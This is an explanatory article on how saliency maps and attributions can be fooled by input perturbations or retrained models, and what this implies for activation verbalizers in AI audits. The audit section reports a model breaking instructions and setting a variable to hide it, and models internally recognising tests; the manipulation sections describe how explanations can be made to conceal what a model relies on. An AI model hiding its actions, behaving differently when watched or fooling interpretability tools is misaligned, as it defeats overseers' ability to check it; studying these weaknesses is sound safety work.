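# Fooling saliency maps and feature attributions, and what it implies for activation verbalizers

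## What are saliency maps and activation verbalizers, and what does it mean to fool one?

A saliency map is a heatmap that explains a single decision by an image classifier. It is laid over the image and is brightest at the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's answer. An activation verbalizer is a newer tool for language models. It is a language model that describes, in ordinary text, the numbers another model computes on its way to an answer. Both tools exist because a neural network reaches its answers through millions or billions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about why it gave a particular answer by reading those weights directly.

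Between 2017 and 2022, researchers showed that they could change saliency maps and similar explanations almost at will without changing the network's predictions. Anthropic has since started using verbalizers as part of testing its Claude models before release. It is not yet known how much of the older work applies to verbalizers, which depends on what each tool computes.

### Scores, gradients and attributions

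An image classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values, and computes a score $S_l(x)$ for each class $l$. It predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods often use the scores from before the softmax, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou did in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), an early study of how to fool such methods.

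The gradient of the score, $\nabla_x S_l(x)$, is a list of $d$ slopes, one per pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the score rises when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. For a toy network with two inputs and the score $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the gradient is $(3, -2)$ everywhere. In a real network, the slopes differ from one image to the next.

An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, and a saliency map is an attribution for an image. The simple gradient method uses the size of each slope. In the form that Ghorbani and colleagues used, it also divides by the total, so that the values add up to one:

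$$I(x)_j = \frac{|\nabla_x S_l(x)_j|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\nabla_x S_l(x)_i|}$$

In the toy network the first input gets 0.6 and the second 0.4.

Slopes are a poor guide where a score has levelled off. Suppose that a score equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the simple gradient gives the input no credit, although the whole score comes from it. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input $x^0$, for example a black image, to the actual input:

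$$I(x)_j = (x_j - x^0_j)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial x_j}\left(x^0 + \tfrac{k}{M}(x - x^0)\right)$$

With a reference of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input an attribution of 1, which is the full score. With enough steps $M$, the attributions add up to the difference between $S_l(x)$ and $S_l(x^0)$.

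Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic version,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R$ is relevance. DeepLIFT, a refinement of LRP, works with changes relative to a reference input instead of raw values.

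Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. Late in an image classifier there is a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to its $Z$ cells, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part:

$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

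All of these methods require access to the network's internals, while LIME and SHAP, two other widely used attribution methods, need only its outputs for many altered copies of the input.

### Activations in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token, every layer of the network produces a vector called an activation, typically made up of several thousand numbers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received from the layer below, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Partway through the network, the activation at one token can carry information about the whole text so far and about what is likely to follow.

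*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. The oldest reader in common use, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. A verbalizer writes sentences instead of single tokens, so it can express far more but can also be wrong in more ways.

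A saliency map shows how an input relates to one prediction, while a verbalizer describes an intermediate state of the network. Much of what that state contains may have no effect on the next output.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, illustrate it with a model that plays the party game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without ever stating it. To find the word, a researcher takes these steps.

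1. The researcher runs the explained model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a second prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question in plain English.
3. As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder positions, just after its second layer.
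4. The oracle generates an answer, one token after another, like any language model.

The addition in the third step follows the formula

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\cdot\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $v_i$ is the recorded activation and $h_i$ is what the oracle had computed at placeholder $i$. The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ and gives it the length of $h_i$. Activations from different layers, or even differences between two activations, therefore enter at the same strength.

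The oracle starts as a copy of the explained model. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle receives activations from a conversation and answers questions about the hidden system prompt that preceded it (the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot). In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, it predicts the tokens just before or just after the recorded activations, which requires no labels and can use any text. Training took 10 hours of processor time on an H100, a data-centre chip, for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B.

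None of this training involved models with secrets, yet the oracles named the Taboo word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On another test, in which the explained model follows a concealed instruction, the oracles scored 59%, compared with 52%. The competing methods were weak, though, and a tool that misses the word about four times in five is better for finding leads than for establishing findings. Karvonen and colleagues note that they did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

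### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle depends on someone asking the right question, and part of its training depends on questions with known answers. Researchers rarely know the right answer to a question about what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids both needs by testing whether a second network can rebuild the activation from its description.

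An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Its first half compresses the input into a bottleneck, usually a short list of numbers, and its second half reconstructs the input from that bottleneck. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the bottleneck is a passage of English.

The first half is the verbalizer, a full copy of the explained model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and at one position in that prompt the activation $h$ takes the place of a token's usual numerical representation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, $z$, about 500 tokens in all. It gets no question and no part of the original text. The second half is the reconstructor, another copy of the explained model, cut off after the layer $\ell$ from which $h$ came. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its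 last activation into a rebuilt vector, $\text{AR}(z)$. Training aims to minimise the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

To report the result on a common scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVE of 0 means it is no better than always returning the mean. At an FVE of 0.7, the error is 30% of the error from always returning the mean.

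Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because an untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a late-layer activation in place of a word. Anthropic gave text snippets to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to name the four or five features that a language model would rely on to predict what comes next. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activations, so its answers were informed guesses about another network's processing. The verbalizer then learned to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it "inevitably introduces unknown biases", and after all later training the verbalizer still writes in the style of the guesses, short paragraphs with topic headings.

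The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor converts each one into a vector. The reward is the negative squared distance between that vector and the original activation, so training makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The same step also trains the reconstructor, by ordinary regression, to rebuild the activations from these descriptions. The objective includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty to limit how far the verbalizer moves from the way it wrote after the warm start.

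The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same recipe to layer 24 of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on ordinary web text.

The objective has no term for truth or readability, and the reward favors only text that the reconstructor can use. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. The readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty.

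### How auditors use verbalizers

Anthropic audits its models for unwanted behaviour before release, and auditors use verbalizers mainly to suggest explanations that they then check by other means. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the first Russian word, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model had used a macro against instructions and set a variable to indicate that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the system card for that model (the safety report published with a release) warns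 that the verbalizer may confabulate, or make fluent, specific claims with no basis in the activation or its context, but treats a concept that recurs across token positions as solid evidence.

A second use is to look for evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The same measure flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

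Such results affect how far anyone can trust the rest of an audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists its analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2 showed the model internally treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An investigator using interpretability tools produced the evidence for those ratings. The published description covers such tools in general, so the 43% is not a figure for verbalizers alone.

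### What counts as fooling an explanation

Fooling an explanation means changing it substantially while the model's prediction stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation of an image's classification fragile if someone can make a second image that looks identical to the first and gets the same label but a very different saliency map. In the better-known adversarial example, a tiny change to an image instead makes the network predict the wrong class. A user who might notice a wrong class may miss a wrong map when the class is correct, and a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy could cut in the wrong place.

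We can write an explanation as $E(x; f, D)$, where $x$ is the input, $f$ is the model being explained, and $D$ is any other examples the explainer relies on. Someone who wants to change the explanation can alter any of the three.

Altering the input means adding a small perturbation to $x$ and leaving everything else unchanged. Anyone who supplies data to the system can try this, even without control over the network.

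Altering the explained model means replacing $f$ with a network that gives the same or nearly the same predictions but different explanations. This requires control over training, which is often held by the developer, who may have a reason to hide what the model relies on.

Altering the examples an explanation method relies on can change the explanation without changing the input or the explained model. Integrated gradients needs a reference input, and a different reference gives a different map. A concept activation vector, a direction in activation space that stands for a human concept such as "striped", is computed from example images that somebody chose. A verbalizer depends on examples more heavily than either, because it learns everything it can write from its training data, including an oracle's question-and-answer pairs or the guesses an NLA starts from.

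The definition of fooling needs some care when the explanation is a text. Computing a gradient map twice for the same input and network gives the same map. An NLA samples its words at random, so two descriptions of the same activation differ anyway, and an experimenter has to show that a manipulation changes the description more than resampling does. Ghorbani and colleagues could compare two saliency maps by counting how many of the most important pixels they share, but somebody has to judge whether two paragraphs of English make different claims.

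A verbalizer receives an activation from the explained model, but not the model's prompt or answer, so any change to $x$ or $f$ affects the description only through that activation. Two inputs can lead to the same output through quite different activations. If their descriptions also differ, the verbalizer may be working as it should.

### Robustness and faithfulness

An explanation is robust if changes that should not matter have little effect on it, and faithful if it matches what the explained model computes. An explanation can have either property without the other.

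A method that ignores the network and always highlights the centre of the image is robust, because no change to the pixels can move its map, but the map contains no information about the network. An attribution can also describe the network correctly and still be fragile. Suppose a network has two inputs and its score is the larger of the two, $S(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At the input $(1.00, 0.99)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the first input gets all the credit. At $(0.99, 1.00)$ the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the second gets it all. The inputs are almost identical and the score is 1.00 both times, yet the attribution has reversed. Both attributions are correct about the slope of the function at that point, though that may not be what a user wanted from an explanation.

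Fooling an explanation method therefore shows that it isn't robust, but showing that it is unfaithful takes a further argument. FVE, the usual measure of quality for NLAs, doesn't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because it compares vectors. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what that activation does in the model.

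## How can a small change to the input alter an explanation but not the prediction?

A network's gradient can change abruptly where its score changes only gradually. In the earlier example, $S(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient switches from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ between the inputs $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.00)$, although the score is 1.00 at both. The graph of this function is two flat planes that meet along the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the slope jumps there but the score doesn't.

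Image classifiers typically contain many creases. They are usually built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero: $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The toy score is a single ReLU plus a linear term, $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the prediction of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its attribution is piecewise constant. A small step from one piece to the next can therefore replace the whole attribution while barely changing the prediction.

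The crease can be rounded off with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The sharpness $\beta$ sets how closely the curve follows the ReLU. With this replacement the maximum turns into the "log-sum-exp" function:

$$S_\beta(x) = x_2 + \text{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\right)$$

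At $\beta = 1$, the gradient changes only from about $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ to $(0.4975, 0.5025)$ between the two points. The score also changes, to 1.69 at both points, so the steadier gradient is the gradient of a different function.

### Searching for a perturbation

Ghorbani and colleagues treated the search for a misleading image as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{D}\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{same predicted class}$$

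Here $I$ is the explanation, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two explanations are, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The paper's main results use $\epsilon = 8$ on a scale from 0 to 255.

$\mathcal{D}$ has three versions, each defining a different attack. The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest for the original image. The mass-center attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and the targeted attack raises the importance of a region the attacker picks. In one targeted example, the network still labels a picture "trailer truck", but the maps from all three attribution methods highlight a cloud above the truck.

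Each attack takes 300 steps from the original image. Each step shifts every pixel value by 0.5 in whichever direction increases $\mathcal{D}$, then trims any change larger than $\epsilon$. The result is the image with the largest $\mathcal{D}$ among those that kept the original label. Because $\mathcal{D}$ already depends on a gradient, choosing a direction requires second derivatives, but a ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except where its slope changes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore calculated the steps on a copy of the network that used softplus instead of ReLU, then tested the finished images on the original network.

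They ran the attacks on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, using 512 photographs it classified correctly from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$, this noise left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after, for simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The top-k and mass-center attacks reduced the overlap much further, without changing the label or greatly changing the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

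The baseline figure overstates how unstable the maps would look to a person. A thousand pixels are only about 2% of the image, and pixels with nearly equal scores can easily cross the cut-off. In the same experiments, random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, but the deliberate attacks did, with the mass-center attack producing the most visible change.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by pointing to the training examples behind it. The influence of training image $z_i$ on test image $z_t$ is

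$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $H_\theta$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. They trained the last layer of a larger network on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers and tested it on 200 more. A single step of size 8, aimed at the three most influential training images, left on average only 2 of the top 5 in place. For one sunflower, the top examples changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network had become more confident that it was a sunflower. Random noise had a much milder effect here: at a size of about 10, the ranking of training images still had a correlation of 0.8 with the original.

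### Why more pixels make the attack easier

For a small perturbation, the change in the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear score $S = w^\top x$ has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, so $H = 0$ and no perturbation can change the explanation. The simplest score that can be attacked puts a curved function $g$ around the linear one, $S = g(w^\top x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w^\top x)\,ww^\top$. Dividing the change in feature $i$'s importance by the importance it started with gives

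$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w^\top \delta)\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

The attacker maximizes $w^\top\delta$ by changing every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. This gives $w^\top\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and all $d$ weights are equal in size, each weight has magnitude $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the sum is $\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so changes that are each too small to see add up to an effect about 388 times that of the same change to a single input with weight 1.

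The images in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, are 32 by 32 pixels, and their $\sqrt{d}$ is only about 55. Ghorbani and colleagues did find the maps for CIFAR-10 harder to disturb than those for ImageNet. But they used a different network for each collection, so the number of pixels may not be the only reason.

This one-unit model leaves something out. The relative change is the same for every feature, so a map that is rescaled to add up to one does not change at all. The perturbation that does most to the gradient is also the one that does most to the score. Adding a second unit removes both limitations. Let

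$$S = g(u^\top x) + g(v^\top x)$$

where $u$ has equal positive weights on one half of the pixels, $v$ has equal positive weights on the other half, both have length 1, and $u^\top x = v^\top x = a$. Brightening the first half by $\epsilon$ and darkening the second half by $\epsilon$ raises $u^\top x$ by $\epsilon\sqrt{d/2}$ and lowers $v^\top x$ by the same amount. To first order the two effects on the score cancel, but the gradient becomes

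$$g'\!\left(a + \epsilon\sqrt{d/2}\right)u + g'\!\left(a - \epsilon\sqrt{d/2}\right)v$$

If $g$ gets steeper as its input grows, importance moves from the second half of the image to the first. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, for a two-layer network, the input direction that most changes the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction. They also measured the angle between these directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be orthogonal.

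### Choosing the whole map in advance

An attacker can go beyond pushing importance into or out of a region. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how to give an image almost any map that the attacker wants. Starting from an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, they used gradient descent to find an altered image $x'$ that minimises

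$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation, $g$ is now the network's full list of outputs, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the second term. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps every class probability from changing, which is stricter than keeping the predicted label the same.

Their main test used VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and 100 images for each of six explanation methods: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. For each run, they drew two test images at random, computed the map of one, and altered the other until its map matched. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat. For another image, they used a target map containing the text "this explanation was manipulated".

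Every altered image kept its label, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001 for all six methods. The attack gave comparable results on three other architectures and also worked on CIFAR-10. It worked even on integrated gradients, which had best resisted the earlier attacks. It also worked on LRP, whose maps are not simply gradients, so the weakness is not limited to plain gradient maps.

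Both groups computed gradients through the classifier, which requires access to its weights. Someone who can also retrain the classifier has more ways to change its explanations.

### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these results geometrically. The inputs that receive the same score as $x$ form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Changing the explanation without changing the score means moving along this surface to a point where the gradient has a different direction. The surface's curvature is the rate at which that direction changes along the surface.

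In the toy example, the inputs with a score of 1 form a right-angled corner at $(1, 1)$. The two points lie 0.01 to either side of the corner, so the perpendicular turns by 90 degrees over a path of length 0.02. Softplus with $\beta = 1$ rounds the corner into a gentle bend with a maximum curvature of $\beta/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The perpendicular then turns by only about 0.6 degrees between the same two points.

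The theorem extends this to networks that use softplus in place of ReLUs. Let $h(p)$ be the gradient at point $p$, rescaled to length 1. If the gradient does not shrink towards zero nearby, then for two neighbouring points $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

The explanation can change by at most the largest curvature in the area, $|\lambda_{\max}|$, times the distance $d_g$ between the two points, measured along the surface. That curvature is at most $\beta$ times a constant $C$ that depends on the network's weights. Two images can look almost the same and still be far apart along a strongly curved surface, so their maps can be very different.

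The theorem covers only the gradient method. It puts an upper bound on how much the explanation can change, so it proves that a low $\beta$ limits manipulation but not that a high $\beta$ permits it. For a ReLU network, $\beta$ is in effect infinite, so the theorem gives no bound. The evidence that curvature makes manipulation possible in such networks comes from experiments in which reducing the curvature undid the manipulation.

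### Smoothing the explanation

In those experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the classifier unchanged and computed the map on a copy with softplus units, a method they call $\beta$-smoothing. As they lowered $\beta$ towards 1, the maps of the manipulated images became less like the attacker's target and more like the original map for all six methods.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, has a similar effect. It averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. For the maximum of two inputs, each copy gives $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, depending on which input is larger after the noise is added. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged attribution moves only from about $(0.53, 0.47)$ to $(0.47, 0.53)$. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network, SmoothGrad with a suitable noise distribution gives the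 same map as β-smoothing. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, one for each noisy copy, while β-smoothing needs only one.

Smoothing makes the attack harder but does not rule it out, because an attacker who knows about it can attack the smoothed map directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, the resulting maps were much further from their targets than without smoothing, and the changes to the image were as visible or slightly more visible.

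Smoothing also makes the explanation less specific to the network. At $(2, 0)$, the second input gets no credit for the maximum, but it gets 12% of the credit for the softplus version with $\beta = 1$. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes smoothing as explaining a surrogate model and calls the resulting distortion an "explanation gap".

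The smoothed network can behave very differently from the original. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) put softplus units into a trained ResNet50, a common image classifier, and its accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Users of β-smoothing would not see this drop, because the original network still makes the predictions. But in a case like this, the map would describe a network that can no longer do the task.

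A moderate amount of smoothing may make a map less sensitive to changes in the input without making it less faithful to the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which sensitivity fell steadily as the noise in SmoothGrad increased from 0.1 to 2.0. The maps' infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of perturbing the input, first fell and then rose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising sensitivity, taken to the extreme, leads to an explanation that is the same for every input.

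How much faithfulness a user loses by smoothing also depends on how it is measured. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), a smoothing method called MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on standard measures but greatly raised it on versions of those measures designed to be robust, possibly because unsmoothed maps pick up fragile features. A user may still want to see those features if the network uses them for the image in question.

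### Guarantees

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against a better one, so several groups have looked for provable guarantees. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved a lower bound on how many of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ under any perturbation up to a given size. They average a saliency map, with values between 0 and 1, over noisy copies of the image. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so no averaged value can change much.

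Let $m_i$ be the $i$-th largest averaged value, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ the greatest length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge m_{2K-i}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$.

Ordinary SmoothGrad was too imprecise to give useful guarantees. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the certificate needs a gap of at least 0.79 between values on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with 8,192 copies, it guaranteed almost nothing. Levine and colleagues got useful guarantees by setting each map's largest values to 1 and all others to 0 before averaging the maps.

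Their ImageNet guarantees hold for perturbations up to a length of 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every value by 8 on the 0-to-255 scale has a length of about 12, roughly 400 times that limit, so the guarantees do not cover attacks of the size that Ghorbani and colleagues used.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels for any attribution method. They mark each pixel as belonging to the top $K$ percent or not, repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image, and certify the pixel if it reliably gets the same mark in more than 75% of them. The guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of 0.10. They compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. At the level of input pixels, they could certify almost no pixels for most gradient-based methods, including integrated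 gradients. LRP and RISE did much better. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

A certified map can still be useless. When Anani and colleagues applied the plain gradient method at the network's final layer, they could certify most pixels because the method produced nearly the same grid pattern every time. In a test with four pictures side by side, those maps identified the right picture no more often than chance.

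Another option is to retrain the classifier so that its maps are stable. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that lowering curvature is not enough, because users look at which features rank highest. In an example from their follow-up, *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023), an altered map at a distance of 0.07 from the original shares only 36% of its top 50 features, while another at a distance of 0.10 shares 92%.

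Their bound on the stability of a ranking has two parts. For features $i$ and $j$, the average gap in importance across nearby inputs is at least

$$h_{ij} - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i - H_j\|$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the gap at the original input, $\epsilon$ is the size of the perturbation and $H_i$ is the gradient of feature $i$'s importance. Training can therefore widen the gaps, reduce the curvature, or do both.

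Under an attack on the ranking, a network trained with both wider gaps and a curvature penalty kept 85.7% of its top 50 features on MNIST, compared with 59.0% for an undefended network. The curvature penalty alone kept 85.2%, so widening the gaps added very little. The gaps mattered more on a dataset of bank customers, where widening them alone preserved all of the top eight features. The curvature penalty alone kept 78.4% of them, less than the 83.0% kept with no defence.

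### Newer image models

Attacks of this kind still work. *eXIAA* (2025) reports changes to saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of DeepLIFT on ImageNet while the predictions stayed stable. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) tested CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP's heatmaps show how well each patch of an image fits a phrase, and they do not rely on gradients. On ImageNet, no class probability changed by more than 0.004, but the overlap between the top patches before and after the attack (shared patches divided by all patches in either set) fell to between 0.45 and 0.55. Roughly two thirds of the top patches therefore stayed the same, so the attack was far from controlling the map completely. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the overlap was higher, at 0.73 to 0.87.

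Mehrpanah and colleagues compared defences on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, which has the same basic design as a language model. They searched for the perturbation that changed the gradient map's direction the most without much effect on the output. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the map kept its direction and 2 if it reversed.

| Training method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
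|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Training on adversarial images | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

A score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees, and 0.11 to about 6 degrees. The transformer's maps were fairly stable without any defence. Both networks were trained from scratch on a small ten-class dataset, so the figures may not hold for large pretrained models.

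The curvature penalty made training about four times slower. Raising the learning rate worked about as well and required no extra computation, because training with larger steps tends to reach flatter solutions. Training on adversarial images also helped, although Levine and colleagues had found that it did not make maps robust in their experiments.

These gains often don't carry over to maps built from a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each input position draws on the others. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the softmax that makes the weights add up to one. A higher learning rate lets attention concentrate on fewer positions, and a perturbation can then shift it further.

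Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that such tests expose weaknesses of the network more than of the attribution method, since two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. If the network treats them differently, a changed map may not be wrong. They would compare explanations only for similar-looking inputs that also receive nearly the same score.

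## How can a model be altered so that its explanations hide what it relies on?

A developer can retrain a network so that its explanations change while its predictions stay nearly the same. A regulator can check a model's accuracy on held-out data, but may need an explanation method to find out whether the model relies on race or sex.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, simulated this situation with US census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, and LRP assigned high relevance to race and sex. They then trained it further with a penalty on the relevance of those two features. The network's accuracy stayed essentially the same, and race and sex no longer stood out in the explanation.

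### Training against the explanation

Most of their experiments used three ready-made ImageNet classifiers: VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Starting from the original weights $w_0$, they searched for new weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w; w_0)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the network's saliency maps are from what the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A saliency map is a function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce both terms together.

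In what Heo and colleagues call passive fooling, the maps become uninformative. One version pushes every map towards a fixed pattern $m$, with ones in a frame around the edge of the image and zeros inside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\|h_i(w) - m\|^2$$

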